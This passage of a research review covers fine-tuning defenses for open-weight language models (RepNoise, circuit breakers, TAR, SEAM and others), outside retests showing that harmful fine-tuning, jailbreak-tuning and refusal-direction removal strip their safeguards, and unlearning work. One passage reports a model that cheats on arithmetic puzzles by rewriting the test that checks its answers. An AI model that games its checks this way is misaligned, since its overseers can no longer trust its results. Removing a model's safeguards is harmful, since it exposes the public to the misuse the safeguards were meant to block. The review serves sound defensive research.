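A model that refuses under disturbance may still have everything it needs to comply. The removal defenses go after that material instead, by minimizing

L_align(θ) − β L_h(θ) + α R(θ; D_h)

L_h is the prediction loss on harmful answers, and it is subtracted so that training favors making those answers less likely. R measures how much usable structure remains in the activations on a set of harmful texts, D_h. α and β are weights.

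Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) developed RepNoise, described in *Representation Noising*, in response to evidence that fine-tuning tends to leave older abilities in place, including the wrapper experiments by Jain and colleagues. The method uses pairs of answers to the same harmful question, one harmful and one safe. The model trains normally on the safe answer. For the harmful answer, the training program passes the activations at every layer directly to the model's output layer and raises the prediction loss there, so that no layer predicts the harmful text well. It also makes the activations at every layer harder to tell apart from random Gaussian noise. Both steps skip the words that the two question-and-answer texts share, mainly the question, so the model can still read questions.

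The argument for adding noise comes from information theory. A model computes its output Y from activations Z, which it computes from the input X, so

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the activations revealed nothing about the harmful text, nothing computed from them could either. But the training program only compares a collection of activations with a collection of noise samples, which is a weaker condition. If the inputs happened to be distributed like Gaussian noise, activations that copied them exactly would match the noise perfectly and keep all the information. The theory therefore motivates the method without guaranteeing that the information is gone.

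Even so, the measured resistance was strong. The researchers prepared Llama-2-7B-Chat with 10,000 pairs from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions and answers in 14 categories, then attacked it by fine-tuning it on harmful answers from the same collection. The table gives a classifier's average harmfulness score, from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.05 before any attack.

| Preparation | 1,000 examples, low learning rate | 10,000 examples, low learning rate | 10,000 examples, high learning rate |
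|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| More ordinary safety training | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Vaccine, ρ = 10 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise without the noise term | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Additional ordinary safety training did not help, and under the weakest attack it left the model more harmful than no additional training did. Most of RepNoise's protection came from its noise term. The method had to change the early layers to work. When the researchers froze the first ten layers while applying RepNoise, the weakest attack brought harmfulness to 0.73. RepNoise had little effect on legitimate use. Scores on seven benchmarks changed by no more than 0.02, and the model learned harmless text-generation tasks as well as the original did.

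The main test was a best case, however, because the defense trained on the same harmful examples as the attack. Scores stayed between 0.00 and 0.14 when Rosati and colleagues withheld whole categories of harm from the defense, but those categories still came from BeaverTails. A different set of harmful questions, written by Qi and colleagues in 2023, broke the defense, as did a thorough search for better attack settings. Harmless training could also weaken it. After the model learned one text-generation task, an attack that normally produced a score of 0.08 produced 0.27.

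RepNoise depends on the attacker's data resembling the defender's. Its loss also constrains only the activations that the released weights produce, not the structure that later updates might rebuild. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the perturbation methods also become less effective as the share of harmful data rises, and suggests that defenses added during alignment may share limits against adaptive attacks.

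Circuit breaking also changes the activations on harmful text, but without making them random. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) compares the new activations h with the original ones h₀, and trains the model to make them point in unrelated directions:

c₁ max(0, cos(h₀(x), h(x))) + c₂ ‖h₀(y) − h(y)‖

Here x is harmful text, y is harmless text, and c₁ and c₂ are weights. The cosine is 1 if the old and new activations point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, at which point the first term stops changing the model. Later layers were trained to use the old directions, so they can no longer continue the harmful answer properly. The second term penalizes any change on harmless text. Training was more stable with the cosine than with a loss from earlier unlearning work, which moves harmful activations toward one fixed random vector and failed to converge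 in this setting. Circuit breaking mainly targets hostile prompts, including ones that supply the start of a harmful answer. Its loss doesn't include simulated fine-tuning, so nothing in it makes the old directions hard to restore.

### Simulated attacks

A developer can also run the attack in advance and train against the outcome. The loss is then

L_align(θ) + λ R(θ′), with θ′ = SimAttack(θ; D_h)

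where θ′ is the weights after a simulated attack on harmful data D_h, and R penalizes whatever the developer doesn't want to find there.

Booster uses the shortest possible simulation, a single step of fixed length a along the harmful gradient g. It penalizes the resulting fall in the harmful loss, which is approximately

L_h(θ) − L_h(θ − a g/‖g‖) ≈ a ‖g‖

The penalty therefore makes the harmful gradient small at the released weights. Suppose an attacker has to move one weight a distance of 5, using a learning rate of 0.1. This takes 50 steps with a gradient of 1 and 500 with a gradient of 0.1, but raising the learning rate to 1 brings the 500 back down to 50. Adam, the optimizer in many of these attacks, also divides its updates by the recent size of the gradient, so a uniformly smaller gradient barely slows the attack. Booster should help more when harmful examples are a small part of a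 customer's data, because the gradients of the harmless examples can then outweigh theirs. Antibody, a later method, also requires the model to still favor a generic refusal after the simulated step.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulated much longer attacks. Their method, TAR, was mainly meant to keep a model from regaining hazardous knowledge. They first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to map its activations on hazardous text to random vectors. This initial safeguard was easy to undo. Accuracy on a biosecurity exam was 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but returned to 61.6% on average after fine-tuning attacks.

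They then ran 750 rounds of tamper-resistance training. Each round begins with an inner loop, in which the program fine-tunes the model on hazardous text for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would. At intervals along the way, it measures a tamper-resistance loss L_TR on other hazardous text and computes the gradient at the attacked weights. The outer loop then goes back to the weights from before the attack and updates them:

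θ ← θ − η (λ_TR ∇L_TR(θ′) + λ_retain ∇L_retain(θ))

Computing the exact gradient would require tracing how the starting weights influenced every step of the attack. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights and applies the gradient computed at θ′ directly to θ. The retain loss, which protects ordinary abilities, combines prediction loss on harmless text with a penalty for moving the activations away from their values before this stage.

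The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. MLAC, which Henderson and colleagues introduced in 2023 for an older type of language model, raises the attacker's own loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make that loss spike in the first few steps of the attack, but it then fell quickly. They got better results by rewarding entropy, which is highest when the model gives every token the same probability. This kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attack.

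The next table gives exam accuracy for the finished models. The figures after attack are averages over 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. General accuracy is accuracy on unrelated exam subjects before any attack.

| Hazardous subject | Accuracy without a defense | Accuracy with TAR, after attack | General accuracy, without → with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
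| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

On biosecurity, the best of the other methods in the comparison let accuracy recover to 61.3%. TAR's resistance was a clear improvement on that, but it lowered general accuracy for honest users by an average of 10.6 points. Training also took a lot of compute, with about 48,000 simulated attack steps in total and eight 80-gigabyte data-center GPUs for a model of only 8 billion weights.

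TAR simulated attacks of only 64 steps during training, but its protection extended to real attacks of 500 steps, which is encouraging. The loss doesn't guarantee this, and at 1,000 steps, resistance varied with the order of the attacker's data. Longer simulated attacks produced longer-lasting resistance, which suggests that its duration depends on the developer's compute budget. Resistance also varied with the type of attack. An attack that trained on harmless text before hazardous text brought biosecurity accuracy to 58.7%, and adding a 64-step version of it to the simulations cut that to 29.7%. Some attacks using LoRA or learning rates not used in the simulations still worked better than the rest. TAR therefore assumes an attacker fairly similar to the simulated ones, and it remains unclear how well it resists other methods or much longer runs.

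Harmless fine-tuning still worked. Training the biosecurity model on economics texts raised its economics accuracy from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its accuracy on hazardous questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. However, the attacks that failed to restore the hazardous knowledge also left the model with poor general accuracy. This benefits the defender, but it could also ruin the model for an honest user whose data happened to contain some of the restricted material.

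The results were much weaker for refusals. The team used 100 rounds and an L_TR that rewards preferring a refusal to a harmful answer. Averaged across five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary chat model and 84.8% for the same chat model with circuit breaking. TAR also lowered the model's score on a ten-point conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3, while circuit breaking lowered it only to 8.0. Keeping removed knowledge from returning seems to have been easier than preserving a disposition to refuse, although the two experiments used different losses and numbers of rounds.

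### Self-destruction

A ruined model is a side effect in TAR and the whole point of the self-destruction defenses. CTRAP reaches it by simulation. After one simulated harmful step, it trains the resulting model to answer ordinary dialogue with a fixed error token. The coupling defenses, SEAM and SDD, dispense with the simulated attack and minimize

L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ; D_h, D_c)

where D_c is ordinary task data and L_couple is low when learning from D_h would damage performance on D_c. SDD does this through its training data. It pairs harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant answers, in the hope that an attacker who trains this habit away will also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

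Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, built the link into the gradients. Their method, SEAM, computes the gradient g_a of the loss on harmful answers and the gradient g_b of the loss on ordinary tasks, and minimizes

L_unlearn + α L_refuse + β cos(g_a, g_b)

The first term makes harmful answers less likely, so the attacker needs more steps. The second trains refusals, and without it the model's general ability fell almost to chance. The cosine term pushes the gradients of the harmful and ordinary losses toward opposite directions, so a step that lowers the harmful loss raises the ordinary one. If both gradients have length 1, their cosine is −0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, each harmful step raises the ordinary loss by about 0.05.

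Minimizing a cosine between gradients requires second derivatives, and for a model with 7 billion weights the full matrix H of these would have 49 quintillion entries. SEAM avoids the matrix by shifting the weights slightly in the relevant direction d and measuring how much the gradient changes:

H d ≈ (g(θ + εd) − g(θ)) / ε

This takes two extra gradients per step. With the cosine term, training took about three times as long as without it.

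The researchers trained Llama-2-7B for 500 steps, using 4,000 harmful examples and 4,000 ordinary instructions. This barely changed the model's general ability before an attack, lowering its average score on four benchmarks from 51.6% to 50.8%. Their standard attack used 1,000 harmful examples and 250 steps. The table gives harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100, followed by general ability, averaged over 20 repetitions.

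| Attacker's learning rate | Undefended model | SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3 / 51.7% | 2.6 / 47.9% |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 / 50.6% | 3.1 / 42.7% |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 / 49.8% | 0.2 / 25.8% |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 / 50.2% | 0.0 / 26.6% |

The model still refused after weak fine-tuning attacks, but after strong ones it produced strings of commas and short words. Attempts to repair a destroyed model with fifty epochs of training on 10,000 further examples raised its general ability from 24.5% to 25.8% at best.

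Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10 and its general ability is above 30%. None of the attacks in the table met both conditions. But when the attacker used only categories of harm that the defense had not trained on, the gentlest attack on Llama-2 met both, with harmfulness of 11.7 and ability of 49.7%. Two of the twenty attacks on other models also met both. A Llama model with 3 billion weights reached harmfulness of 17.5 with 40.4% ability, and one with 8 billion reached 12.6 with 35.5%. The 8-billion-weight model had lost 6.3 points of ability before any attack, far more than Llama-2 had.

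An attacker who wants to avoid the trap might add ordinary data to the attack, so that the updates no longer follow the harmful gradient alone. When the researchers tested this on Llama-2, giving the ordinary data more weight raised harmfulness from 3.1 to 9.4. General ability rose slightly to 44.6%, still far below the undefended model's 65.7%. However, they stopped at a weight of 0.2, when harmfulness was still rising and just short of their threshold. Very slow training also brought harmfulness close to the threshold, reaching 9.9 with ability of 39.2% after 12,500 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001. At the same rate, 50,000 steps destroyed the model.

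SEAM relies on the attacker following the harmful gradient, and it makes the two gradients oppose each other only at the released weights. It doesn't protect against an attacker who doesn't use gradients. Removing the refusal direction from the weights, using Arditi and colleagues' method, succeeded on 98% of harmful requests with SEAM and 99% without it. When Wang and colleagues trained the defended model on 500 longer and more varied refusals, using a method similar to Abu Shairah and colleagues', the attack's success rate fell to 36%.

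## Tests of fine-tuning defenses under longer and different attacks

Other researchers have repeated the developers' attacks on these defenses, varied them and run them for longer.

### Repeating the original attacks

In December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues retested RepNoise and TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They used the defended models the developers had released, and mostly kept to attacks that the developers claimed their defenses could resist.

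Repeating an attack was enough to break both defenses. The original test of RepNoise presented the harmful examples in the same order every time, so it always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times at each learning rate. At the two higher rates in the original test, the worst of the five runs produced a model almost as harmful as the ordinary Llama-2 chat model after the same attack.

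TAR's developers had reported that two attacks failed completely and that a third raised accuracy on the biosecurity exam to about 45%. In the retest, each of the three attacks raised accuracy above 60% in at least one of five runs, close to the model's accuracy before TAR. The published figures fell within the range of the new runs, but an attacker can repeat a failed attack and keep the best result, and a single run can't show how good that result will be.

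The training software also affected the results. Both teams had written their own attack programs. When Qi and colleagues switched to a widely used one from Hugging Face, the attacks became more reliable, and the RepNoise model was as vulnerable as the undefended one.

Changing the learning-rate schedule helped explain how TAR worked. In some attacks that TAR had resisted, the gradients were extremely large in the first few steps and the loss spiked. Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting updates damaged the model so badly that the rest of the training couldn't restore the knowledge. When they raised the learning rate more gradually, the spike mostly disappeared and the attack succeeded consistently. An earlier version of TAR had resisted only at the start of an attack, and some of that weakness seems to have remained.

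Fine-tuning on the biology text that TAR was supposed to leave alone also restored much of the hazardous knowledge, so the choice of data mattered less than one might expect. Tamirisa and colleagues had claimed robustness only under the tests they considered, and the retest showed that an attacker could get outside those tests with small changes.

The first TAR model that the developers released still had some of the knowledge it seemed to have lost. It scored near 25% on the exam in its standard format, but above 45% when the researchers put the questions in the model's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o read off its answers. The developers then found that biology text had contaminated the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities, and they released a second version. This version passed the chat-format test, but it often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions such as what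 microbiology is.

The second version had other side effects that the original tests had missed. Its general exam score fell by about as much as the developers had reported, but its score fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on school mathematics problems and from 54.7% to 21.1% on programming problems. It also answered 18.8% of one set of harmful requests, up from 4.3%, perhaps because the training that removed weapons knowledge also weakened its tendency to refuse.

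### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues varied the length of training instead. They applied six defenses (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They then fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful questions and answers for three epochs, at three learning rates. This gave 72 defended runs, and they measured harmfulness and general ability 21 times during each.

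In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release. The StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average, but the increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520, and an increase of 0.022 is too small to show that a defense failed. The Llama-3.1 results are stronger evidence of failure, because at the highest learning rate the six defended versions ended between 0.515 and 0.527, close to the undefended model's 0.528.

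The table shows four other cases at the highest learning rate. General ability is average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests.

| Defense and model | Harmfulness | General ability, release → end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.013 → 0.393 | 45.1% → 53.7% |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.028 → 0.521 | 57.4% → 50.1% |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peak of 0.363, then 0.241 at the end | 45.5% → 25.5% |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 42.5% → 37.8% |

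The attack on the model defended with Vaccine made it both more harmful and more capable than the released version. CTRAP is meant to ruin a model that is attacked, but the model's capability fell by only about 7 points. VAA did ruin Qwen3, leaving its accuracy near chance.

VAA on Zephyr was the only clear success, holding at all three learning rates. However, it would have given honest users a less accurate model, since the defended model started at 42.5% accuracy and the undefended Zephyr at 66.4%. Zloczower and colleagues also point out that the attack ran for only three epochs, so a longer one might still succeed.

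Most of the defenses were described as delaying the attack, but the delay was often short. In most runs with a defense, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, after about as much training text as with the undefended model.

The experiment used one random seed per run and one harmful dataset, and it didn't include any defense that works by removing harmful information, such as RepNoise. Zloczower and colleagues also adapted SAM-unlearning to refusals, although its developers designed it to remove knowledge. These limits make the comparison between defenses uncertain. They cast less doubt on the poor results of the defenses as a group, because the attack was ordinary and the researchers didn't adapt it to any of them.

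### Searching for the best attack

A real attacker could also try many settings and keep the best. To imitate this, Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models with up to 8 billion weights against nine kinds of tampering, including two that used only harmless data. For each pair of model and attack, they ran an automatic search over 40 combinations of settings and picked the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its accuracy on MMLU-Pro.

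Every model scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT under the attack that damaged it most. For 14 of the 21 models, that attack was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which is fine-tuning on harmful examples written like jailbreak prompts. Its average score was 0.84, compared with 0.82 for plain harmful fine-tuning, so an attacker would gain little from the more elaborate method. Larger models were no more resistant in a smaller test. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights scored 0.86 and a Llama-3 model with 70 billion scored 0.93.

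Comparing base models with their post-trained versions gave no general answer about which training choices last. In the Qwen3 family, post-trained models were usually less harmful than base models after the attacks. For the model with 4 billion weights, harmfulness across the malicious attacks averaged 0.76 for the post-trained version and 0.84 for the base model. In the Llama-3 family the effect was reversed, most clearly in the smallest model.

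The ratings behind the scores suggest why. After attack, the post-trained Qwen3 models refused more often than their base models and gave worse answers when they complied. The post-trained Llama models refused about as often as their base models but gave better answers, so an attacker who removes the refusals keeps the usefulness that post-training added. The difference between the families is hard to trace further because Qwen's developers haven't published details of their alignment training.

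Hossain and colleagues also tested five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other teams had released. Only TAR clearly lowered the worst-case score, by 0.12. But the TAR model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was about 18% before any attack, while the undefended model's was about 45%. About 8 points of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

The team then rebuilt seven defenses from their published descriptions and applied them to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. T-Vaccine and CTRL cut the Llama models' accuracy to 7–9%, and the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness.

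Several of these defenses were designed for a weaker attacker, so the researchers also tested an attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the data was harmful. They tuned the settings of two defenses against this attack. Booster then cut the score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama-3-8B base model. A version of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under full-strength fine-tuning, the tuned defenses all ended at 0.82 or higher.

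### Attacks without fine-tuning

Most of these defenses address an attacker who trains the model. Wang and colleagues had already found that SEAM didn't stop an attacker from removing the refusal direction. Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested attacks without training more systematically in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026). They attacked models protected by SEAM or TAR with two well-known methods that require little compute. Attack success, which had been below 10% in most tests, rose to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, the defense and the set of harmful requests.

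The attack success rates are high partly because Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of up to 96 variants of the attack worked. With a single variant chosen in advance, the attack succeeded against SEAM on 58% of one set of requests, compared with 73% for the full search. Against TAR, it succeeded on 6%, compared with 26%. TAR therefore offered some protection here, but it also lowered the model's score on a general exam from 68.0% to 47.4%.

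Kuo and colleagues argue that these defenses make harmful training difficult but leave the model's harmful knowledge in place, so an attacker can reach it another way.

They also proposed a partial remedy, an added training objective called ART. It simulates one of the attacks during training and makes harmful answers less likely in the attacked model. The table gives attack success on harmful requests for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

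| Defense | After fine-tuning | After an attack without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

Adding ART to SEAM or TAR lowered the success rate of the attack that doesn't use fine-tuning by 16 to 20 percentage points. On its own, ART lowered it by 34 points but had no effect on fine-tuning attacks. Even against the best combination, the attacker succeeded 43% of the time with one method and 67% with the other. In a small Gemma model with no other defense, ART also raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%.

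TAR's figure is 83.0% in this table but 26% in the main experiment, although both used the same model and source of requests. The training settings apparently differed, which suggests that a developer can't count on getting the better version of TAR. SEAM also resisted fine-tuning poorly, in contrast to its developers' results, but Kuo and colleagues trained it on different data.

### Is delay worth having?

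A defense that eventually fails may still make an attack harder. Qi and colleagues grant that some defenses might increase the average resources attackers need without improving the worst case, and they compare such protection with the ratings of safes. One standard rating certifies that a safe can resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, which buyers find useful even though no safe can resist forever. Defenses could carry similar ratings, as long as their developers state the attacker's tools and time.

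Delaying an attack is most useful when something else limits the attacker. A fine-tuning service can cap the number of steps and screen out most harmful data, and Booster's result on Qwen3 shows that a defense can help substantially under those conditions. A modest defense may also stop an honest user from removing safeguards by accident.

Making an attack on an open-weight model longer usually adds little to its cost. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of fine-tuning steps cost tens of dollars, so a defense that made an attack ten times as long would add a few hundred dollars. This would discourage some casual users, but hardly anyone with a serious plan to cause harm.

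It also takes only one person to remove a model's safeguards, because they can then publish the modified model for everyone else to download, whereas each burglar has to break into a safe from scratch. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

An attacker needs skill and suitable training data as well as computing power. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of a barrier the data would be. But an automatic search like the one in TamperBench replaces some of the skill with more computing, and ten examples can be enough to remove refusals.

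Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, propose a measure that gives a defense credit for delay. They track accuracy on a biosecurity exam and on general exams during an attack, and calculate

score(t) = (1 − hazardous accuracy at step t) × (general accuracy at step t)

The final score is in effect the average over the whole attack, so a defense that fails later scores higher, but this advantage almost disappears if the attack continues long enough. For example, if a model has 60% general accuracy throughout and its hazardous accuracy jumps from 25% to 65% when the defense fails, its score is 0.45 before the failure and 0.21 afterwards. Over a 500-step attack, a defense that fails at step 400 averages 0.40, and one that fails at step 50 averages 0.23. If the attack runs for 5,000 steps, the same two defenses average 0.23 and 0.21.

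Even with attacks of only 500 steps, the defended models that Dahlgren and Muhamed tested did not score clearly better than undefended ones. The highest-scoring defended model, a Llama 3 with latent adversarial training, scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for an undefended Llama 3.1. With 100 questions per exam, that difference is too small to mean much. TAR came last of eleven models at 0.145, because it kept hazardous accuracy low but lost most of its general ability. The highest score, 0.358, went to Microsoft's small Phi-3 model, which has no specific defense against tampering. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully selected and synthetic training data might explain the score, but they didn't test this.

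### What developers test before release

A publisher that can't count on a model's refusals lasting can estimate how much harm the model could do without them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, and a computing budget that could run to millions of dollars. The attacker could train the model much further but couldn't build a comparable one from scratch.

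Further reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance easily cut the larger gpt-oss model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to close to 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. The team then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

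In biology, the additional training improved the model substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. It still scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, where it was one point ahead. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than an open model from DeepSeek. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

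In cybersecurity, the training made little difference. The model's score on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Without hints, neither model solved any of the harder exercises, which simulate an attack on a network. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which brief specialized training was unlikely to fix.

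OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities already available in open models, and the results contributed to its decision to release the model. The case for release therefore rested on the model's limited abilities and would not apply to a more capable model with equally fragile refusals.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Their specialized datasets were fairly small, their tools were simple, and they didn't try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. They also compared gpt-oss with open models that they had not fine-tuned in the same way, which would tend to exaggerate how much gpt-oss added. Because a series of releases could each add only a little to what was already available and still reach a dangerous level together, they recommend that publishers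 consider a model's absolute risk as well as the increase over existing models.

Few other developers have reported anything similar. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released between January and October 2025, one from each of ten organizations, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Only the documentation for gpt-oss reported tests of tampering. None mentioned training to resist it, though six mentioned selecting training data for safety. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) likewise found no public evidence that open-weight developers were thoroughly testing what their models could do with the safeguards removed.

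Developers may have done work that their technical reports don't mention, and the survey doesn't cover models released after October 2025. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers may not be using these techniques, may be using them without saying so, or may lack techniques that work. The outside tests make the last explanation easy to believe for training that resists tampering. But a lack of working defenses doesn't explain the missing tests, since a developer can fine-tune its own model on harmful data whether or not it has a defense.

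## How shared representations affect what can be removed

An attacker can usually remove a model's refusals and keep its abilities, because the two barely depend on each other. A developer who tries to erase knowledge of dangerous biology often damages knowledge of harmless biology too, because both rely on much the same parts of the network. Researchers call this sharing of internal structure entanglement. It should help developers when a wanted behavior is entangled with the model's abilities, because an attacker who removes the behavior also damages those abilities. It should hinder them when they try to remove unwanted knowledge that is entangled with useful knowledge.

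### Measuring entanglement

*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) measures entanglement by comparing a model's activations on texts about two subjects. It averages the final-layer activations over each text, so each text is a point and each subject is a cloud of points. The variance entanglement score compares the spread within the clouds to the distance between them, so a lower score means less entanglement. The researchers checked the score against two other measures of the distance between clouds.

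Researchers can estimate how much unlearning one fact will damage another by comparing the weight updates that would make the model forget each. If the two updates have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.84, forgetting one fact damages the other about 84% as much. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, found this degree of overlap between the facts that Paris is the capital of France and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. The overlap between the Paris fact in English and the same fact in Russian was only 16%. Unlearning, which means training a model to lose something it already knows, can therefore damage related facts while leaving the target fact largely intact in another language.

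### Building separation into training

To test whether entanglement makes unlearning harder, researchers need models that differ in entanglement but were trained on the same data. Gradient routing can produce such models by controlling which weights each training example updates, so that one kind of knowledge collects in a chosen part of the network.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of every layer for biology: one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units. The training program treats three groups of articles differently:

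- For biology articles, it computes all the gradients but sets those outside the reserved part to zero, so only the reserved part learns.
- For a random tenth of the other articles, it switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
- For the remaining articles, it trains every weight as usual.

After training, the developer deletes biology by setting the reserved weights to zero.

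Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on an equal mixture of biology and other text, and counted the steps until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything. The table compares the fine-tuned model with models that had never trained on the filtered articles and with one treated with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). RMU, a common unlearning method, pushes the activations on unwanted text toward a random direction.

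| How the developer removed biology | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, after ordinary training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and earth science | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The original training data contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology, so the attacker needed about two-thirds as many to restore what masking had removed. Masking also weakened the model's general knowledge, which it learned as if trained with about 5% less computing power. This weakness may explain some of its resistance, since in the later stages it relearned at the same rate as an equally weak filtered model.

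The method tolerates labeling mistakes better than filtering does. In a smaller experiment, the researchers tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model performed as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. The unlabeled Spanish text had mostly changed the reserved weights, apparently because those weights were already handling Spanish. Leakage into the remaining weights shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

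*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested larger models, with up to 5 billion weights. Each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity, had its own removable module. Deleting a module resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, and much better than unlearning after training. But the simulated attacker fine-tuned on only about half a million tokens, and the researchers expect a larger attack to recover part of the knowledge even from filtered models.

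Routing can also isolate a disposition. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight model on arithmetic puzzles where it could cheat by rewriting the test that checked its answer. A monitor caught only one kind of cheating, and the training program let the flagged attempts change only a set of added weights that could later be removed. With those weights in place, the model used that kind of cheating on up to 38% of attempts. Without them, it cheated in any way on 1.6% of attempts, below its starting rate of 4.7%. This shows that a developer can isolate and delete an unwanted tendency, but not that the tendency would stay away under adversarial fine-tuning.

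### The price of forgetting in six models

In September 2026, Wybitul and colleagues used selective gradient masking to vary entanglement without deleting anything. They trained six models of the same size on the same Wikipedia data, applying the masking during the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training steps. By all three measures, biology moved further from other subjects as the share of masked steps rose, with the largest change between 40% and 60%.

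They then tried to make each model forget biology with three methods:

- Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology, especially on tokens the model predicts confidently, while training on other text.
- Weight divergence regularization trains on other text while pushing the weights away from their starting values.
- RMU disturbs the activations on biology text and holds the others steady.

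The researchers compared the models when the biology loss had risen by 0.4, meaning the typical probability given to the correct token had fallen by about a third. They measured damage as the rise in loss on unrelated articles.

| Method | Damage in the most entangled model, relative to the least entangled |
|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times |
| RMU | About 4 times |
| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 times |

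The last difference is within the margin of error. Of the six models, the one with 20% masking also broke the pattern under RMU, with about as little damage as the well-separated models. On medicine, chemistry and earth science, which overlap most with biology, weighted gradient ascent again did about four times as much damage to the most entangled model, but RMU showed no clear pattern.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may have changed properties of the models other than entanglement. But the data and unlearning methods were the same for all six models, which rules out the main alternative explanations in earlier work. The unlearning method mattered even more than entanglement, since RMU did about a hundredth of the damage that weight divergence regularization did. Low damage doesn't guarantee lasting removal, though, and Shilov and colleagues reversed RMU's unlearning in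 50 steps.

### Why unlearned knowledge returns

To see how unlearning can fail, suppose a model stores facts about capitals in three weights, all equal to 1, and the strength of an answer is the dot product of the weights with the fact's activations. France has activations (3, 1, 0) and Spain has (3, 0, 1). The first activation represents what the facts share, such as the idea of a capital, and the other two are specific to each country. Both answers have a strength of 4.

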